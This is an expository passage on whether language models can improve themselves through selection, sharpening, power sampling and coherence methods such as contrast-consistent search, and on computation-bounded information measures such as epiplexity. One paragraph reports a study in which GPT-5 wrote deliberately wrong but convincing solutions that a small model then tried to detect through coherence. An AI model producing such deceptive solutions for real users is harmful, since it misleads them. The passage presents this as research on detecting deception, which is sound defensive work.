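Self-training may therefore help when a fact is half learned or half forgotten, and an average over trivia questions could easily hide this. However, when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A filter that relies on this kind of checking therefore cannot remove outdated answers.

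### From fifty samples to one

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-50 selection by plain log-probability on mathematics, logic and science questions, plus a number game. Selection beat a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding was harder to beat, but selection did so for every model on at least one task, and on every task for at least one model. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

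In some cases, more samples made the results worse. Llama3.2-3B was too weak on some tasks for its probabilities to be a useful guide. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on school mathematics, selection favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning. Length-normalized probabilities and majority votes generally improved results more than the plain log-probability did.

They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses and drew one response per question from each. Compared with the original model's greedy decoding, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, 12.5% on logic questions and 1.8% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 8.9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These gains are relative, so a 19.2% gain would take a model from 40% accuracy to about 48%.

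The results show that training can give a model a good part of the accuracy gained through selection, although Phi3.5-Mini did not fully match best-of-50. They also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Huang and colleagues tuned the training settings and report the best checkpoint of each run. If they used known answers to make those choices, the process relied on some outside information.

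### The same gains without training

If sharpening only brings out what a model already holds, it should be possible to get the benefit without changing the model's parameters. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sampling directly from what they call the power distribution, which is proportional to p^α, where p is the original model's probability for a whole response. Tomihari and Sato later pointed out that this distribution is the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective above.

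Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In the example with A and B, with α = 2, low temperature gives the first token weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so the chance of starting with A falls from 40% to 31%. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole responses, giving A a weight of 0.16 against 3 × 0.04 for the three that start with B, so the chance of A rises to 57%. The power distribution gives more weight to openings that lead to a few highly probable responses than to openings that lead to many less probable ones.

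Sampling from it exactly would require adding up the powers of all possible responses. Karan and Du instead used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two candidates:

1. Generate a block of text, 192 tokens in their experiments.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions by their probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how readily the rewriting step produces each of them. Accept the new version if the corrected ratio is above one, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
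4. After ten rewrites, add another block and repeat.

The table below shows the effect of this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4. The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning on MATH problems, with rewards based on checking its answers.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
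| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling used no training and no outside answers, so the ability to solve those extra problems must already have been in the model's parameters. However, low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. The most striking result in the comparison is for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, where power sampling scored 73.2% and reinforcement learning scored 13.4%. Part of that gap arose because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from its original 21.3%.

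The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Others have since made it more efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the power distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain how to continue, so their sampler focuses its rewriting on those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate responses in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy.

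Power sampling helps less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary sampling at a moderately low temperature. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on MATH-500 for three models. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it brought no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning with checked answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% under power sampling. The algorithm only approximates its target, and the approximation is worse for long texts, so the sampler, rather than sharpening itself, may account for part of the failure.

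Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids that difficulty. They let the original model write the AIME solutions, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the reinforcement-learned model's, they inserted the reinforcement-learned model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the improvement. Accuracy was 18.4% with the borrowed tokens, but only 14.7% when they made the original model start with the same word and then use its own preferred token at the points of disagreement. At those points, training on checked answers had therefore taught the model something other than greater confidence in the token it already preferred. Whether that counts as a new ability is a separate dispute.

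### What training can store

Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled solutions to 500 problems. In their tests, the original model scored 50.8% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with power sampling. The fine-tuned model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at a low temperature, so it matched power sampling with much less compute per answer. If a power-sampled solution takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, generating the 500 examples took as much as about 4,400 ordinary solutions. The fine-tuned model would save that much compute in fewer than 600 questions, not counting the compute used for fine-tuning.

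The training here stores information about where each opening is likely to lead. In the example with A and B, a sampler identifies A as the better opening by generating and comparing continuations. The fine-tuned model has to favor A in its first token, before any continuation exists. Tomihari and Sato prove that adjusting the token probabilities cannot, in general, reproduce the power distribution without information about the possible continuations. That information has to come either from extra sampling when the question is asked or from training beforehand.

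Self-training cannot make every model reliably produce its likeliest response. Huang and colleagues construct a two-token model in which the likeliest response starts with a word that the model's features cannot distinguish from another word. Every model of that design gives the two words equal probability, so none can give the likeliest response a probability above one half, however long it trains. Sampling several responses and picking the likeliest would still find it. Real networks are far more flexible, but they also have finite capacity.

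The more important restriction is that training reduces only parallel computation. In best-of-50 sampling, the fifty attempts can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. Training can replace them with one good attempt, but it doesn't shorten the reasoning within that attempt. In Karan and Du's mathematics experiments, power-sampled solutions were slightly longer than ordinary ones, at 679 tokens compared with 600.

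Serial computation is different, because each step needs the result of the one before. One example is squaring a number, taking the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors nobody knows, and repeating this on the remainder a thousand times. A language model applies a fixed number of layers to each token, so it can't carry out an arbitrarily long chain of steps within a single token. It can get around this by writing out intermediate results, which it can then read back and continue from. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training cannot in general compress such a chain into an immediate answer.

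Trial division of 8,051 can be done in parallel, because the model can test each divisor without knowing the other results. Training can also store the result of any calculation, serial or parallel, as a memorized fact. But memorizing that 8,051 = 83 × 97 doesn't make the model better at factoring other numbers, and each new result has to be calculated and stored in the parameters separately.

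## The argument that making beliefs consistent makes them more accurate

Sharpening treats each question separately. A model's answers to different questions can contradict each other, and removing the contradictions can make the answers more accurate. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The squared error of a probability is its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. The two errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever statement is true. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the model becomes slightly more accurate without any information about which statement is true.

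### The guarantee and its limits

A set of probabilities is coherent if it could come from a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent set there is a coherent one with a lower squared error, whatever the facts turn out to be. Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to a broad family of other error measures. The philosopher James Joyce used results of this kind to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

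The reason is geometric. The probabilities of n claims are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible state of the world is also a point, with coordinate 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The coherent sets are the weighted averages of these possible states, and they form a convex region, which means one without dents or holes. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of the region brings it closer to every possible state at once:

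(distance from old point to truth)² ≥ (distance moved)² + (distance from new point to truth)²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance moved. In the example, each probability moves by 0.1, so the squared error falls by 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

Making beliefs consistent does not improve the accuracy of beliefs that are already coherent. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a false claim and 0.1 to its negation has a total squared error of 1.62, but no contradiction to remove. For the sealed coin, 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails is just as coherent as 0.5 for each.

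Making a model's beliefs about linked claims consistent can change its answers, for better or worse. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Ann is older than Beth", 0.9 to "Beth is older than Cara" and 0.6 to "Cara is older than Ann". At most two of these can be true, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 2, but they add up to 2.4. The nearest consistent probabilities are about 0.77, 0.77 and 0.47, which changes the model's answer on the third claim from true to false. If Ann is the oldest and Cara the youngest, this corrects the model's only mistake, and its squared error falls from 0.38 to 0.33. If the true order is the reverse, the squared error falls from 1.78 to 1.46, but the model has lost its only right answer, and its beliefs are now consistent but wrong on all three claims.

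### The same guarantee for a language model

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, apply this geometry to whole language models. They require a model to give the same distribution of answers to a question and to any rewording that keeps its meaning. Their method replaces the original model π₀ with π̂, the nearest model that meets this requirement. If the ideal model π* meets it too, then

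E[B(π* ‖ π̂)] ≤ E[B(π* ‖ π₀)] − E[B(π̂ ‖ π₀)]

where the averages run over prompts. B can be any Bregman divergence, a family of measures of difference that includes squared distance and the KL divergence. As before, the error falls by at least the distance moved.

Suppose a model gives the right answer probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another that is equally common. The nearest coherent model, measured by squared distance, gives it 0.7 under both, and the squared error of that probability, summed over the two wordings, falls from 0.26 to 0.18. The guaranteed gain grows with the disagreement between wordings, so a model that makes the same mistake under every wording gains nothing.

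Some rewordings change the right answer a little, so even the ideal model isn't perfectly coherent. The improvement is still guaranteed if the ideal model is close enough to coherent. For squared distance, this means that the ideal model's squared distance from coherence must be less than a quarter of the squared distance that the correction moves the model.

Mohri and colleagues also analyse a two-step correction. The first step makes the answers agree without requiring their probabilities to add up to 1, and the second returns to the set of permitted models. With the KL divergence, the first step takes geometric means, which in the example are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. For squared distance, the KL divergence and many other measures, the two steps produce the same model as the direct correction.

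They show that no single correction improves a model by every such measure, except under very restrictive conditions. Choosing the correction that does best against the least favourable measure doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the example, measures can conflict if the answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 is wrong. Moving both probabilities to 0.75 lowers the total log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) from 3.00 to 2.77, but raises the total squared error from 1.06 to 1.125. A claim that coherence makes a model more accurate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure of accuracy.

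The theorems also assume that any blend of two permitted models is itself permitted. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally satisfy this, so training one to be consistent may not find the nearest coherent model.

### Looking for consistent answers inside a model

The first well-known attempt to find truth through consistency didn't retrain the model at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves like truth:

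1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself no longer stands out.
4. Fit a probe, a simple function that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

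The fitting uses no correct answers. It minimizes the sum, over all questions, of

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes incoherence. Giving 0.5 to everything would make it zero, so the second term penalizes indecision.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The activations evidently held information that the answers did not reflect. But the method only sorts statements into two groups, and Burns and colleagues used the test answers to decide which group to call true.

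Later work used logical connections beyond the one between a claim and its negation. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the probe's objective to any set of logically linked claims. In deductive closure training (2024), Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues had a model write statements that followed from or contradicted a starting text, and estimate how likely each was to be true. They then fine-tuned the model on the most probable set without contradictions, so the method is a self-training loop.

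### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much closer to the results of training on correct answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with unlabelled examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. A set of labels receives the score

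U = α × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part measures mutual predictability. The model sees all the other examples with their labels and predicts the missing one. If the labels all follow one idea that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, each is easy to predict from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would be predictable too, so the second part counts violations of simple rules, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be right.

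Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search builds one up gradually. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight. It then picks an example, assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The search keeps the change if the score rises, and may keep it even if the score falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the labels or uses them as examples in its prompt.

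| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Comparison labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) | 53.0% |
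| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the model was using patterns that human labellers could not have reliably taught it. Wen and colleagues also used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a chat assistant on the resulting preferences. When rated by another model, the assistant scored the same on average as one trained on high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

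To see where the method fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than chance. The method finds a distinction that the model already associates with the task, and nothing in the poems or the instructions suggested that mentioning the sun made a poem better.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, gives reasons to discount some of these results. Much of the gain seems to come from showing the model what the task looks like, since even examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one prompted with correct labels. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100%. On the misconception questions, the consistency rule relied on the correct labels,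 because it put all true answers to a question in one group and all false ones in another, so a single obviously false answer could determine the labels of the rest.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the search. On the task of comparing replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added about 10 percentage points, while the simpler self-labelling methods mostly stayed flat or collapsed. They did not test internal coherence maximization at that size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches a model something new, whereas a small one mostly brings out what it already knows.

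### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

χ = log₂ p(a₁ | q₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | q₂; q₁, a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | q₃; q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) + …

Each answer is conditional on the earlier questions and answers. In theory the order of the questions doesn't matter, but for real language models this is only approximately true.

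The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most popular answer to each question, just as the most likely response may not begin with the most likely token. In one of the paper's examples, a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3, while four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, have probability 0.175 each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a total probability of 0.35, so each is more popular than mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

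These numbers are also description lengths. An efficient code based on the model's probabilities needs about 1.74 bits for the first pair and 2.51 bits for the second, so the most coherent answers are also the ones with the shortest description. A standard way to avoid overfitting, which means memorizing accidents of the training data, is to prefer hypotheses with short descriptions. It maximizes

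(accuracy on N labelled examples) − √[(2 × description length + c) / 2N]

where c depends on how small a chance of failure one wants to allow. With few labels the penalty matters a great deal, and with many it fades.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers using Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The algorithm picks a question at random, discards its current answer, shows the model all the other questions with their current answers, and draws a new answer. Repeating this enough times produces sets of answers with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where a larger β favours the most coherent sets more strongly. No theorem guarantees that the number of repetitions needed is practical. Debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other's, is the same algorithm with two questions. Internal coherence maximization instead scores each answer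 given all the others, including later ones.

A description length depends on the code, and the code comes from a prior, the probabilities that one starts with. The main theorem concerns the choice of prior. It gives a lower bound on accuracy of roughly the form

accuracy ≥ A − b × KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is the prior, Q is the distribution of answer sets in the real data, and neither A nor b depends on P. The closer the prior is to reality, the better the guarantee, and a pretrained language model is the closest one available. The bound describes unusually bad outcomes and may lie far below typical performance. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and have not compared coherence with other ways of avoiding overfitting. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples. They conjecture, but have not proved, that coherence alone works as well because pretraining has already supplied their equivalent.

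The supervision comes from the pretrained prior. The procedure uses no correct answers to the questions at hand, but the model has learned from a large amount of human text which answers tend to occur together. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised. The procedure does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the connections between answers were already in the starting model.

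The main experiment gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 100 school mathematics problems at a time. Over 40 rounds of sampling, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test questions. The average peak was 45.9%, but identifying a run's peak requires knowing the correct answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on this benchmark under different test conditions, so the improvement may largely be the model recovering ability it already had. The process sometimes collapsed when it drew only on the latest answers, so half of each draw came from the original context.

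Another of their experiments used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to applied mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. When a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored the solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. Deliberately wrong solutions may be easier to detect this way than a model's unintentional mistakes.

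### Consistent answers to a different question

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that consistency doesn't single out truth. They prove this for contrast-consistent search. Suppose a probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both of the method's penalties are zero. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the questions. The objective therefore doesn't favor truth over these properties, and the result depends on which property is easiest for the probe to learn.

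Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That prompt did describe Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so predicting her opinion wasn't unreasonable. They also found that a standard statistical method with no consistency requirement gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search. The success of contrast-consistent search is therefore weak evidence that making beliefs consistent makes them more accurate.

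They expect the problem to remain even as methods improve, because predicting human text requires a model to represent what many different people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a religious sect can be highly consistent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a related doubt. People have reason to make their beliefs coherent because they are trying to represent one coherent world, but the text that language models learn from generally contradicts itself.

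In reply, Wen and colleagues designed mutual predictability to rule out properties that merely satisfy logical rules. It should exclude arbitrary labels, but a character's opinions can also be predictable from one another. Qiu and colleagues answer that a false system of beliefs has to fit everything else the model has learned. A conspiracy theory may be internally consistent but contradict much of the pretraining text, which lowers its joint probability. This argument is stronger for fringe beliefs than for popular errors, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior is enough to identify a single best set of beliefs.

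More recent tests support the objection. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to each mathematics problem, chosen at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

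Canavan and colleagues found two further weaknesses. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method that relied on those unlabelled examples ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than about 75% of the time. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. The researchers didn't test internal coherence maximization itself, but a related method that needs less compute, so its performance under these conditions remains unknown. They also point out that in real use, without correct answers to compare against, nobody would notice such failures.

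### Scattered errors and linked truths

Making beliefs consistent improves accuracy most when a model's mistakes are independent and the truth of each statement is connected to the truth of the others. Suppose five statements must be either all true or all false, and a model judges each one correctly with probability 0.7. If its mistakes are independent, changing all five judgements to match the majority raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. If one misconception causes all the mistakes, the five judgements already agree, and accuracy stays at 70%. If the model is right about each statement only 40% of the time, with independent mistakes, matching the majority lowers accuracy to about 32%.

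Making beliefs consistent works well for school mathematics because correct calculations reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach many different answers. A widespread misconception is much harder to correct this way, since people repeat it along with beliefs that support it. Isolated facts, such as a stranger's telephone number, have few connections to other beliefs that could expose a mistake.

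Qiu and colleagues hope for far more from a model that could reason at length about everything in its pretraining data and look for the beliefs that best explain it. They cite special relativity, which grew out of a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the accepted account of fast-moving objects. The relevant observations were already on record. A search for contradictions could have revealed the conflict, but someone still had to derive a new theory to resolve it.

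## The argument that computation creates knowledge for a limited learner

A person can know all the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. Pomerance knew the rules of arithmetic, which determine the factors of 8,051, but he ran out of time before finding them. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain what he would have gained by finishing. The answer matters for closed loops because a model might be able to gain knowledge from its own outputs if computation alone can give a limited learner new knowledge.

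### The scandal of deduction

A standard account measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. By this measure, every theorem, including "8,051 = 83 × 97", carries 0 bits because it is true in every possible situation. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever the premises are, so it rules out no possibilities that the premises don't already rule out.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) quotes the question he imagined a clever student asking: "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Carl Hempel held that a theorem is new only psychologically, because we had not noticed that our assumptions contained it. Michael Dummett thought such views made mathematics pointless, since anyone who accepted the axioms would already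 know all the theorems. Logicians call such a reasoner logically omniscient, and no person or computer meets that description.

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that in a suitable notation we could see at a glance what follows from what. For statements built from "and", "or" and "not", a truth table is such a notation, since it lists every combination of true and false. But the table doubles in length with each added basic statement, so twenty statements need about a million rows and a hundred need about 10³⁰. No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. For arguments that also use "all" and "some", no procedure can decide the validity of every argument, however long it runs.

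Hintikka's own solution separated depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. But on his definitions, any argument that a truth table can check is uninformative, even if the table has 10³⁰ rows. D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade arguments by the temporary assumptions they require. Suppose that either the train or the bus is running, and that Ann can get to work on either. To conclude that she can get to work, we assume first that the train is running and then that the bus is, though the premises contain neither assumption. A computer can quickly check arguments that need no such assumptions, and each extra layer of them makes checking slower. On this account, a deduction is more informative the more work it takes.

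### Uncertainty about a settled fact

Suppose a reasoner knows that 8,051 is the product of two primes. The smaller one must be among the 24 primes below 90. If the reasoner treats these as equally likely, it has log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of uncertainty. After dividing by the first twelve primes without success, it has about 3.6 bits. After twenty-two failures, only 83 and 89 remain, which leaves 1 bit, and the next division shows which one is the factor. Shannon's measure gives 0 bits throughout because it describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

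Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reasoner with a chosen family of predictors V, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family achieves on Y when given X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. The usable information is the difference:

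I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this measure equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is narrower, processing the data can increase the measure. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure, gives decryption as an example. In public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so they carry all the information about it. But a predictor that can't break the cipher can use almost none of that information. Breaking the cipher by computation alone would make the information usable without any new evidence about the message.

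The measure has drawbacks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that usable information doesn't generally add up the way Shannon information does. Finzi and colleagues point out that the measure limits the time a predictor may take to answer, but not the time needed to find that predictor. It also measures how well the best predictor does, not how much a learner had to acquire to become that good.

### Separating structure from randomness

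Epiplexity is meant to fill these gaps. It starts from two-part descriptions of a dataset X. One part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the other is a code for the actual data based on those probabilities. P must be able to calculate the probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T. The best program, P*, minimizes the average total length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

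where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The two parts of the best description then have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner.

Suppose there are four ways to describe a dataset of 10,000 bits:

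| Program | Length of program | Code for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Uses a few common patterns | 500 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Uses many patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Simulates the process behind the data | 300 | 100 | 400 |

If the simulation takes too long for the learner, the third program is the best, and the dataset has 2,000 bits of structure and 5,000 bits of randomness. For a learner with time to run the simulation, the same dataset has only 300 bits of structure and 100 bits of randomness. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

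Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the program length from the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts. If Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th batch of data just before the network trains on it, then

structure ≈ Σ (Lᵢ − L_final)

The estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the losses on five batches are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. Coin tosses give an area of about zero because the loss never falls. A simple repeating pattern gives a small area because the loss falls almost at once. The area is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

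This estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between their predictions at every step. The sum is approximately the length of a code from which one could rebuild the student. This method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order.

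### A short seed and a million unpredictable bits

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed program G that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. No fast algorithm can distinguish its output from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. (Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the length.) One theorem in the epiplexity paper says that

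H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε − c

where U_k is a random seed, "Poly" stands for a learner limited to fast algorithms, and c is a constant. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, and the last two terms are negligible, the time-bounded entropy rises by about 999,744 bits. Shannon entropy stays at 256 bits, since the seed determines everything else.

The proof shows that a fast program that predicted the generator's output well could be used to distinguish that output from coin tosses. Probabilities add up to one, so a program can save t or more bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all n-bit strings. If a fast program saved that much noticeably more often on the generator's output, checking for the saving would be a fast test of whether a string came from the generator, and by assumption no such test exists. Summing the probabilities of saving at least t bits over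 every t shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + nε bits. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

The extra bits are random and contain almost no structure. A companion theorem shows that the output's epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. The best fast description treats the output as coin tosses, so a model trained on it would learn next to nothing, even though the computation has increased what the model can't predict.

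The theorem shows that the data-processing inequality has no exact counterpart for limited learners. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can't raise the total of structure and randomness by much more than the length of that program. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend looking for useful synthetic data in the output of processes that are hard to reverse. Their theorem guarantees only that the results can be unpredictable, so they used experiments to look for structure.

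### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a next value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In the experiment, networks of the type used for language models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates are for 100 million tokens of these final rows.

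| Rule | Next value of a cell | Training loss | Structure | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | High | Medium |

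Under rule 15, every 48 steps just shift the row 48 places, which a network can easily learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks found no pattern. Rule 54 produces small shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can gradually improve its predictions as it learns more about them. The three programs are almost identical and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced data with much for the networks to learn.

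A network may even have to learn a skill that the program behind its data doesn't use. In another experiment, a program drew a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The program didn't need to estimate any probabilities because it had the whole table. The networks saw only part of it, so to predict the sequence they had to use the visible probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. Their predictions came close to the best possible. The estimated amount of structure was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

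Rearranging existing data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of human chess games, with the final position written either before or after the moves. The moves determine the final position, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. The networks trained with the position first predicted the text less well but acquired more structure. After fine-tuning, they matched the networks trained with the moves first at chess puzzles and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

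### Structure as a substitute for computing power

These results depend heavily on how a network has to answer. In another test with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out a row after every four steps. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and the estimated structure grew as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated structure dropped sharply. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly, so they didn't need to know about the travelling shapes.

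The epiplexity paper explains the size of the game-playing program AlphaZero's network in the same way. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but a player with limited time needs a large store of knowledge about positions. In this sense, the computation creates knowledge that is useful to any player who can't carry out the full search.

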